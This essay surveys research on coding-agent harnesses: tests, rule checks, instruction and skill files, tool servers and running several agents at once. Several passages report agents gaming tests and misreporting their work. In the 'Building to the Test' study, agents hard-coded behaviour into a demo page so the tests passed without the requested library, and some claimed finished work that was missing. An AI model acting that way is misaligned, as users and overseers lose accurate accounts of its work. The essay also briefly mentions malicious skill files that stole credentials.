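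Telling an agent which existing tests matter appears to work better than telling it to write tests first. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a map from each source file to the tests that depend on it, and let the agent look up which tests to run after a change. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, the share of previously passing tests that the agent broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Instructions to write tests first, without the map, raised it to 9.94%. The map helped mainly by preventing patches that broke hundreds of tests at once. About a third of the agent's patches still broke something (25 of 74, against 26 of 86 without the map), and the agent solved slightly fewer issues. The model was small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, and a leading model of late 2026 might need less help.

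Automatic checks help least when an agent is almost sure to fail or succeed without them. In *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025), agents converted software to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, with or without a program that checked their work. Two models failed all 20 attempts either way, and a third passed 18 of 20 in both cases. When the third model had less room for context, it passed 3 without the checker and 1 with it.

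### Turning written rules into checks

Teams often write their rules in an instruction file, with no guarantee that the agent will follow them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns such rules into programs. A model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own and sorts it by kind, then a coding agent writes a small check to enforce it. For example, the instruction file of Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids the command `npm run compile`. If an agent tries the command, ContextCov blocks it and shows the agent the rule and what to do instead.

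Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on 300 SWE-bench tasks from 12 projects, using rules drawn from the projects' own documentation. When the rules were only in the prompt, 67.0% of the finished changes complied with all of them, compared with 88.3% with ContextCov. When a second model reviewed the work against the rules and sent comments back, only 50.3% complied, which was worse than having no reviewer.

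The compliance figures are biased in ContextCov's favor, because Sharma measured compliance with the same checks that had given the agent feedback. People examined a sample of the violations that the checks had flagged in the existing code and found that about one in six were not real. The benchmark's own tests are better evidence because they are independent of the rules. By that measure, the agent solved 57.3% of the issues with ContextCov and 53.0% without it, a small but statistically significant gain. However, ContextCov also allowed up to five rounds of correction, which the agent with only a prompt didn't get. All three arrangements failed on 109 of the 300 tasks, mostly, it seems, because the agent never worked out the bug.

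OpenAI has taken the approach further than any experiment. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at the company that started with an empty project in August 2025 and decided that people would write no code. Five months later its agents had produced about a million lines, and the company estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on an underspecified environment, not on the model. When the agent failed, the engineers worked out what tool, document or check it was missing and had it build that.

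The team divided each area of the product into fixed layers and enforced the order with custom linters and structural tests, which the agents wrote. The linters' error messages include instructions for fixing the violation. When a written rule wasn't enough, the team turned it into code. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand, until they wrote their preferences as mechanical rules and had agents scan for violations on a schedule.

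It is a success story from a company that sells the agent. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, no second team built the same product another way for comparison, and Lopopolo admits that nobody yet knows how such a codebase holds up over years. It does show engineers putting most of their effort into checks and the agent's surroundings, even with unlimited access to one of the best agents available.

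### Passing the test without doing the job

*Building to the Test*, by Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), provides the best evidence that a strong test suite can mislead. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table as a library, a set of parts that other programs can use. Their 222 tests checked how the table behaved on a demonstration page, because a table does nothing until a page displays it.

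The six runs without access to the tests passed between 148 and 189 of them. Eleven of the twelve runs with access used the tests, and each of those eleven passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had built some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code in one of these runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another agent reported that it had finished the library, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

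The prompts had explicitly called for reusable parts. Six of the runs with access also included a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal. Claude kept all the behaviour in the library in each of its three runs with that warning, but in only one of three with a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 mostly ignored the warning. The numbers are tiny, but the failure is easy to understand because nothing tested for the reusability the user had asked for. A structural rule requiring the page to take its sorting and resizing from the library would probably have caught most of these cases, but someone would have had to think of adding it.

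Other studies report similar behaviour. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, some attempts restricted a program's input so much that its main loop never ran, which left very little to prove. *AgentSWE* (2026) found that agents fitted the examples they could see and claimed to have finished work that their own records showed was unfinished. Outright cheating seems rarer. Wu and colleagues found it in only 2 of their 2,000 runs, on small problems where the whole task was to pass the tests.

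Tests written by people miss faults too. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the tests for 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were too weak to tell a right solution from a wrong one. Agent-written tests can look thorough but check very little. Böckeler let her agent write all the tests for the dashboard and then ran mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether any test fails. In one file, the tests had executed every statement but missed 13 planted faults. A large test of the whole application had run that file's code incidentally, without checking its output.

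### An old practice, and where judgement comes in

Types, tests and linters are decades old, yet Böckeler had to remind herself why static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, had been so little used. She concludes that it now takes less effort and is more useful. An agent can write a custom rule in minutes, where she would previously have had to learn an awkward configuration language, and agents make many basic mistakes that she wouldn't. Lopopolo says teams normally postpone the strict layers until they have hundreds of engineers, but agents make them worth adopting much earlier.

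An engineer who already valued tests starts with most of the relevant knowledge. The experiments can't show whether some engineers set up checks much better than others, because the researchers set up the checks themselves. The experiments support premise 1, at least for weaker models and harder tasks, but neither support nor weaken premise 2.

Agents can also write the checks. At OpenAI they did, while people set priorities, turned users' complaints into acceptance criteria, and judged the results. Someone also has to notice when the checks are making the code worse. Böckeler's limits on file and function length led her agent to do some useful tidying, but in the front end it kept splitting components until long lists of values passed through chains of them. She had also noticed that a change to how users pick a date range touched more than 40 files, a problem no linter had flagged.

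Models can notice some of these problems. Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the whole dashboard, using detailed prompts from a specialist in software design, and identified the date-range problem and several others that Böckeler thought valid. Sharma's AI reviewer, by contrast, led the agent to keep making changes without progress. The prompts may explain the difference, or it may be that Böckeler read the advice before anyone acted on it.

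How much judgement the work takes also depends on the codebase. A typed language comes with a type checker, and clear boundaries between a project's parts make structural rules easy to write. Andreas Kling had an old version of his browser code to compare against, while OpenAI's team started from scratch. Old systems without tests are the hard case, and Böckeler observes that the harness is "most needed where it is hardest to build". An agent can easily write tests that record what such a system does today. But some of that behaviour will be bugs, and some of the apparent bugs will be things customers rely on, so somebody who knows the business has to review the tests and identify the real bugs.

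## Documentation, instruction files and tool servers

Someone who knows which quirks of an old system its customers rely on can write tests for them, but it is quicker to describe them where the agent will read the description. Karpathy used the term "context engineering" for choosing what the agent reads, and many engineers consider this the main part of the new skill.

### What an agent doesn't know

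A coding agent begins each session with no memory of the project. Whatever it works out is lost when the session ends unless the agent or a person writes it down. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that fixing the same kind of bug a hundred times doesn't make an agent any better at it. The model's general knowledge also stops where its training data ends, so the agent may write code for an old version of a library.

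An agent can learn a lot by searching the project, as it did when it found the function that averages the shop's ratings. But it can't read everything, and some facts aren't in the code. Suppose the shop's project has a folder called `old_tax` that no other code uses, but the accountants run its code once a month from their own computers. An agent tidying up the project could reasonably delete the folder.

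### Instruction files and skill files

An instruction file is a plain text file, usually named AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public projects have an AGENTS.md. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 679 instruction files and found that about 65% of their rules were facts about the particular project, such as where it keeps a password.

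The harness loads the whole instruction file at the start of every session. Claude Code puts it in a message just after the vendor's standing instructions, with a preface telling the model to follow it exactly (Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). The project's code reaches the model only later, as the output of a tool that reads files, and this difference matters a great deal when the instruction file is wrong.

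A skill file holds a procedure for one kind of job, such as adding a payment provider to the shop. It starts with a short description, followed by the instructions, and sometimes comes with scripts or reference documents in the same folder. The agent first sees only the name and description, and loads the rest if the task seems to match. A project can therefore have many skill files without filling the context, but the agent has to recognise when it needs one.

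People share skill files freely. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million in *SkillsBench* (2026), and half had main documents shorter than about 1,200 tokens. Installing a stranger's file is risky because the agent may follow its instructions and run its scripts with the user's access. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skill files on a major marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

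### One call to a tool server

A tool server connects an agent to things outside the project's files, such as a database, a bug tracker or a web browser. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that one server can work with many agents.

Suppose the programmer who repaired the shop's product page wants to know how many products will now show "No reviews yet". The answer is in the live database, and the team has a tool server that can read it.

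1. At the start of the session, the harness asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool needs. One entry is `run_query`, which runs a read-only database query.
2. The harness puts the list into the context, next to the built-in tools for reading and editing files.
3. The programmer asks the question. The model returns a request for `run_query`, with a query it has written to count the products without reviews.
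4. The harness checks that the user allows this call and passes it to the server. The server runs the query and returns the number 412.
5. The harness adds the number to the context. The model returns a message telling the programmer that 412 products have no reviews.

The model picks a tool by name from a list and fills in the inputs without accessing the database itself, so it depends heavily on the tools' descriptions. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names.

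### What each tool costs

Every tool description takes up room in the context, even if the agent never uses the tool, because the harness normally sends the whole list with each request. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server whose 98 tool descriptions took about 23,000 tokens, or roughly 235 each. With the small models that the researchers ran on laptops, the descriptions made up 60% to 73% of the first request. The models did not call 39 of the tools in any scored trial.

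Descriptions can be much longer. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens, close to 950 each, and some set-ups used more than 134,000 tokens before the user had typed anything.

A long list of tools also makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models picked the right tool about 10 percentage points less often when they had 100 to choose from instead of 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports losses of 10 to 16 points for the same increase. The models in *HumanMCP* are old, and a leading model of late 2026 may cope better with a long list, though the list would still take up space in its context window.

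The simplest remedy is to connect only the servers a project needs. Another is to let the agent search for tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) had more than 18,000 tools, too many for any model's context, so it gave the agent two functions, one that finds tools matching a description and one that calls a tool by name. Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic ReAct*, used a similar search to load up to 50% fewer tools with no drop in the number of tasks completed. A third remedy is to have the model write a short program that calls the tools, so that it needn't handle each call separately. Vendors can build the last two into the harness, which would leave the user with less to get right.

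There is good evidence that tool servers help agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), most models were more accurate and took fewer steps when given MCP tools. For coding agents, the argument rests mostly on common sense, since an agent can't count a shop's products if it can't reach the shop's database. Many other jobs need only the project's files and the command line.

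### Experiments on instruction files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the best-known test of instruction files, at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. They used two sets of Python tasks. The first was the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a sister set to SWE-bench Verified. Those projects had no instruction files, so the agents generated them with the command each vendor recommends. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less famous projects whose developers had written their own files. There, the researchers compared no file, a generated file and the developers' file. This table shows the share of those 138 tasks that each agent solved:

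| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, generated files lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points and the developers' files raised it by 2.4, but neither change was statistically significant. The success rate was about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a barely significant difference. The weakest model gained the most from the developers' files and the strongest lost a little, but each of these per-model figures is uncertain by about 4 points either way. On the SWE-bench tasks, generated files barely changed the success rate.

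Generated files raised costs by 20% on the SWE-bench tasks and 23% on the new ones, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. This extra work raised costs without solving more tasks.

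Many of the instruction files included an overview of the project, as vendors recommend, but agents did not reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes several times, even though the text was already in its context.

In their most useful experiment, reported in an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the 12 projects and ran the tests again, leaving out Claude Code to save money. With that documentation gone, generated instruction files raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points on average and did better than the ones the developers had written. A generated file mostly repeats what the agent could have read elsewhere, so it helps only when there is no other documentation.

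*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models, using 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 scored runs. Claude Code and Codex worked with no instruction file, with the whole file in every request, or with a set of reference pages to consult when they chose. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs, respectively, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%. Khatri estimates that a study this size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, so these figures can't rule out a moderate benefit.

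Khatri's account of the failures is more informative. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the login had failed. In another, it had read in the code which inputs to reject, but it wired up the check incorrectly. No line in a general instruction file would have prevented either mistake.

One line in the instruction file for a project called opshin did change how Claude Code worked. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session instead of 3.7, and its sessions were about a quarter shorter. This comes from a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed it only after the fact, but it makes sense because the agent had no other easy way to find out that the tests were slow.

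### Why the studies disagree

Lulla and colleagues had Codex redo 124 changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md instruction file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and Codex wrote 17% fewer tokens. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct, and only looked over 50 of the results to make sure that Codex had made a serious attempt.

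The studies don't contradict each other about success, but they disagree about cost, and differences between their tasks may explain part of that. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, in projects whose instruction files described the code's structure and conventions. A good description might save an agent some searching on a small job, while on a larger one, instructions to test and explore could add more work than the description saves. This is only a guess, and it fits badly with the finding that overviews didn't help agents reach the right files.

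Khatri suggests instead that the earlier results clash because one team tested Codex and the other tested Claude. He reasons that an instruction file can only make a visible difference on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those tasks differ from agent to agent. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too, and it did no better than the other agents.

Zhang and colleagues reported that every kind of rule file they tried with Claude Code raised its success rate, by 7 to 14 percentage points. They picked 58 tasks that the agent solved in one or two of three attempts, where a file has the most room to help. Rules drawn at random from other people's files helped as much as carefully chosen ones, and rules for web pages helped slightly more on Python tasks than Python rules did. The researchers think any set of instructions makes the model work more carefully.

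Chance could be a simpler explanation for most of the gain. Without any rules, the agent solved 50% of the 58 tasks in one experiment and 60% of the same tasks in the next, a 10-point difference due to chance alone. Zhang and colleagues also left out project-specific facts, which make up the largest part of what people write in instruction files, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of those facts.

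They then removed 18 general rules one at a time. The three rules whose removal clearly hurt results were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". The four whose removal helped were all positive instructions, such as following the code style or handling edge cases. Only the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself. The pattern is believable because agents try to handle edge cases without being told, and often do more than the user wanted.

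### Documentation the model has never seen

The largest gains come from supplying facts missing from the model's training data. Next.js, a framework for building websites, changed considerably in version 16, after many models' training data ended. Its maker, Vercel, tested a dozen agent set-ups on 21 tasks, with and without documentation supplied through AGENTS.md. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* shows that, as of March 2026, every set-up improved with the documentation, by between 9 and 34 percentage points. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%.

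Vercel designed the tests, and tasks about new features are bound to favour new documentation. Still, these gains are far larger than any in the experiments on ordinary Python projects, where an agent could find most of what it needed in the code or already knew it from training.

How the documentation reaches the agent also matters. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a 100% pass rate with an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation in AGENTS.md. A skill file, which Vercel's engineers had expected to do better, reached at most 79%, and only when the agent was explicitly told to use it. Otherwise, it was no better than having no documentation. The likely reason, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, is that the agent doesn't have to decide whether to look something up when the text is already there. Vercel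 still recommends skill files for procedures, such as upgrading a project to a new version.

Next.js now automatically adds a short block to a project's AGENTS.md, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know". The block instructs the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code. In version 16.3, Next.js also removed the documentation tools from its MCP server. Because the vendor has written the important instructions, users need no particular skill to benefit from them.

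### Skill files written by people and by agents

The strongest evidence that supplied context helps comes from SkillsBench. Its latest version, from June 2026, has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering. People wrote or selected the skill files for each task, and automatic tests checked whether the agent succeeded. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of agent and model, three times per task with the files and three times without. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

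On three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skill files. One session studied the task and wrote the files, under instructions not to solve the task. A new session then tried the task with only those files.

| Agent and model | No skill files | Written by the agent | Curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
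| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The curated files raised agents' results by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the agents' own files lowered theirs by 8.1 to 11.5. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that people know something agents don't. In 10 of the 12 sessions that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the agent-written files, which explains the lack of a gain but not the loss. In some Claude Code runs, writing the files used up the time for the task. In others, the files contained mistakes stated with confidence. An instruction in one file to treat a 3D scan's measurements as millimetres made the final answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept that reading as well.

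The agents also wrote their files without having done the job, whereas people who write a good skill file have usually done the work and seen what goes wrong. An agent that wrote one after several failed attempts, and could see the test results, might do much better. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), rules that a program improved in this way matched or beat hand-written ones.

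The gains from curated files are probably larger than most users would see, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and chose files of much higher quality than the average public file.

Curated files raised the success rate on the 16 software-engineering tasks from 37.6% to 49.2%. Of the eight fields, only mathematics had a smaller gain than these 11.6 points, while natural science gained 28.8. Li and colleagues think that models have already learned most of what a programming guide would tell them. Agents did slightly worse with the files on some programming tasks, including translating a program from Python to Scala, where a general recipe may have replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen unaided.

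The best files supplied one specific thing the agent didn't know. In a task on flood risk, agents without a skill file tried various statistical methods they improvised and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the method the US Geological Survey uses and the function that performs it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. A hydrologist who had never used a coding agent could have written that line.

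Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7. Length matters less for cost. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, cut skill files by up to 54% and saved nothing, because the files were a small part of what the agent processed. The choice of model mattered much more. A larger model succeeded 18 to 27 percentage points more often, but each task cost 4.6 to 6.5 times as much.

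### Files that go out of date

A line in an instruction file can become false when the code changes, and agents tend to follow it anyway. Xu and Wu tested this in October 2026 with much newer models, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for progress messages when the team had long since moved to a logging system.

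The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu blame the way model developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. The agent receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, so it follows the file when the two conflict.

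One sentence in the user's personal instruction file fixed the problem. It instructed the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and every test passed. The instruction would be wrong for a team that has just documented a new convention but hasn't yet updated its code, though the agent's report would at least alert somebody to the conflict.

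Stale files are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after they were created. In another survey, a program found that the instruction files of 23% of public projects referred to code that no longer existed.

### A short instruction file, before and after

Here is the kind of file that the online shop's team might write on its first day with an agent:

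```
You are an expert Python developer. Write clean, readable code.
This is an online shop. shop/ holds the application, templates/ holds
the pages and tests/ holds the tests.
Follow the existing code style. Indent with four spaces.
Handle edge cases.
Run the full test suite after every change.
Use print() for progress messages.
```

The agent can see that the project is an online shop and what the folders contain, and a linter can enforce the indentation. Similar advice about style and edge cases did not help in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Running every test after every change may waste hours, and the line about `print()` will do harm as soon as the team changes its mind. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) lists similar faults that researchers have found in real files, including bloat, conflicting instructions and rules that belong in a linter.

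A better file could be this short:

```
- To test one file: make test FILE=tests/test_reviews.py
  The full suite takes 25 minutes and runs on the build server.
  Don't run it here.
- Prices are whole pence. Don't convert them to decimals.
- old_tax/ looks unused, but the accountants run it every month.
  Don't change or delete it.
- Our payments library is newer than your training data.
  Read docs/payments/ before writing code that calls it.
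- Don't refactor code that the task doesn't need.
```

Almost every line contains something that the agent would be slow to discover or likely to get wrong. The lines are also specific enough to check, unlike an instruction such as "write clean, readable code". A program could verify on every change that `docs/payments/` still exists, and a test can catch a price with a decimal point. Once the team has such a test, it hardly needs the written rule.

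Nobody has tested these two files against each other, and the second combines lessons from separate experiments. There is little evidence for the usual advice about layout. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had validated the common rule of thumb to stay under 300 lines, or Anthropic's advice to put instructions at the end of a prompt. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* cites comparisons that found only limited differences between formats, lengths and positions, although agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.

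### How rare the ability is

The most valuable lines in the second file come from knowing the business. A manager who has never opened a code editor might have written the warning about the accountants. People can copy the line about refactoring, which suits almost any project, and the sentence that fixed the stale files, and Next.js already generates its own warning.

The remaining skill is judging which facts the agent lacks, which takes some experience with agents. Someone who has watched an agent run a 25-minute test suite four times will think of adding the warning. Riedl and Weidmann tried to measure this same ability to work out what a partner knows and needs to be told. But watching for mistakes and writing down the missing fact doesn't seem to require a rare talent.

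It is much harder to tell whether a line has helped. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point improvement reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Agents also vary so much from run to run that a better result after adding a line is little evidence that the line helped. Experienced users may therefore be confident about instructions that do nothing, and many of the tips they pass on may be no better than random ones.

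These experiments support premise 1 when the user supplies a fact that the agent needs and can't easily find, but mostly don't support it for general advice. They provide little evidence about premise 2, because the researchers compared files and not the people who wrote them. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* comes closest to comparing people, and there a file pooled from all the developers worked better than each developer's own.

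## Running several agents at once

An agent with good checks and the information it needs can work for an hour unsupervised, and the person who set it up can use that hour to start others. Programmers call this orchestration. It involves dividing work among several agents, keeping them from interfering with each other, and combining and checking the results. It seems to be the part of the supposed new skill that least resembles ordinary programming.

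### The steps, and who does them

Suppose the online shop's programmer wants gift vouchers at the checkout, a new layout for receipt emails and a faster product search.

1. She splits the work into jobs that touch different parts of the code, and writes a request for each.
2. She isolates the agents by giving each its own copy of the project, so that one agent's half-finished edits can't break another's tests. A common way to do this is a worktree, a feature of the version-control program Git that makes a second working folder with its own record of changes.
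3. She runs the agents, and each edits its own copy until its checks pass.
4. She merges the finished copies into one version. Git stops if two agents have changed the same lines.
5. She reviews the result and runs the full tests on the combined version. Many teams also review each change before they merge it.

Git's protection in step 4 is weaker than it looks because Git can merge changes that don't work together. Suppose the voucher agent changes the function that totals an order so that it also returns the discount, but the email agent's code still expects a single number. Because the two agents edited different files, Git merges their work without reporting a conflict, and every receipt fails.

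The simplest arrangement is one person running several independent agents. Willison (2026) describes having six terminal windows open in November 2025, each running the same upgrade request on a different plugin. The jobs were in separate projects, so he had nothing to merge.

The other arrangement puts a lead agent between the person and the other agents. The lead divides a large task, writes a request for each subagent and combines what they return. Every subagent starts with a fresh context, so its long search through the code doesn't fill the lead's context. Cursor used this arrangement on a large scale in January 2026, when hundreds of agents spent close to a week writing a web browser from scratch. Some agents planned, others did the planned work, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. Together they wrote over a million lines of code. At first the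 project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions, but Willison later got the browser running and found its pages legible, with obvious glitches.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

Suppose each task needs 50 minutes of an agent's time and 10 minutes of a person's attention, to write the request and read the result. The person has 60 minutes in an hour, so she can finish at most 6 tasks. Each task occupies an agent for an hour, including the 10 minutes when she is dealing with it, so 6 agents are enough to reach that limit. A seventh would only wait for her. If a task takes *a* minutes of agent time and *h* minutes of attention:

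- agents one person can keep busy = (a + h) / h
- most tasks she can finish in an hour = 60 / h

| Agent time per task | Attention per task | Agents she can keep busy | Most tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.5 | 6 |
| 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 | 12 |

Halving the attention each task needs doubles the number of tasks a person can handle per hour, but making the agents twice as fast doesn't raise that limit. Opening more sessions helps a person who runs two agents and could run six. Once they are running six, any further gain has to come from needing less attention per task.

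Automatic checks save attention because they reject bad work before a person reads it. In the earlier example, the agent gets 60 of 100 attempts right. If she spends 10 minutes on every attempt, each good result takes her nearly 17 minutes, and she finishes 3.6 tasks an hour. If checks catch 90% of the wrong attempts first, she reads 64 attempts to get 60 good ones and finishes 5.6 tasks an hour.

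Real limits are lower, because two agents may finish at the same moment and returning to a half-forgotten task takes time. If returning takes 3 minutes per task, the limit of 6 falls to 4.6. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the person to the part of a program that can't run in parallel, which limits the program's speed however many processors it has. He thinks most people can properly review the work of only a "low single digit" number of agents. He recommends reviewing several results in one sitting and keeping hard problems, where the main work is judgement, out of parallel work altogether.

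### Seven engineers and 5,305 transcripts

In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a note on its own use of agents. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January. The author used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work without AI, then divided that by the time the person had spent. Time spent was the total of all ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, and a window counted once even if they were typing to several agents.

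The estimated savings ran from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents:

| Staff member | Main agents running, on average | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Estimated time savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 times |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 times |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 times |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 times |
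| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 times |

A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, but on average between two and three agents were working at a time. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for verifying the result, after which an agent could sometimes run alone for one to three hours or more.

The number of agents can't explain the whole difference, though. A ran 2.2 times as many main agents as G and had 5.5 times the estimated savings. He may have delegated better, chosen tasks that suited agents, or gained from using the tool for nine times as long each day.

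The author regards all these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons:

- People do things with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one person, that applied to about 47% of the estimated time without AI. In A's most extreme session, two messages had an agent evaluate 23 software tools, supposedly 13 hours of human work. Few people would have spent 13 hours on it.
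- On average the model's estimates fell within a factor of two to three of human ones, with occasional larger misses, and in most of the 34 cases with a human estimate to compare, they were too high. When staff estimated their own savings, every answer was below the measured figure.
- The staff were specialists in their own work and would have been faster than a generic experienced engineer.
- Transcripts leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four has gained 2.5 times overall.

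The note also doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings. It covers seven people in one month, nobody assigned them a number of agents to run, and the extra tasks that parallel agents make possible may be less valuable. The author suspects, however, that METR's earlier randomised trial missed any gains from parallel work because developers did one task at a time.

### How coordination fails

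Agents that share a task, unlike independent ones, have to cooperate, and they were bad at it in early 2026. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same open-source project. The features are compatible but usually need changes to overlapping code. The agents worked in separate copies of the project and could message each other. A task counted as solved if their changes merged and passed the tests for both features.

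Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but didn't help them succeed, even though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do, as with the shop's receipts. One pair divided the lines perfectly but never discussed which values their code should use.

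Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures closely. In 42% of them, one agent had said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One such agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later said it had, but the merged code did not contain it. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions. Better prompts improved results only marginally, so a user's skill at wording requests would have helped these teams little.

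Agents do better with newer models and a different team structure. In a May 2026 follow-up with GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026), a lead agent that combined the others' work turned most of the conflicts into passes. Of the remaining failures, 87% came from the lead combining the work incorrectly or incompletely.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a manager agent that mapped which parts of a project depend on which, assigned the parts to other agents, and merged each finished piece. Each of the other agents had its own worktree and had to test its work before handing it in. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the score for rebuilding Python libraries from 53.1% to 59.1%, but it cost more than four times as much as a single agent and took more than twice as long. Doubling the number of steps a single agent could take barely helped,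 so a larger budget alone doesn't explain the gain.

Four agents did better than two or eight on the libraries. On a second benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce research papers in code, a single agent scored 57.2%, a team sharing one folder scored 55.5%, and a team with worktrees scored 63.3%. The developer Peter Steinberger, whom Willison quotes, nevertheless keeps most of his three to eight agents in one folder because that gets things done fastest. This may work for him because he chooses the jobs and watches the screens himself.

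### Splitting along the structure of the code

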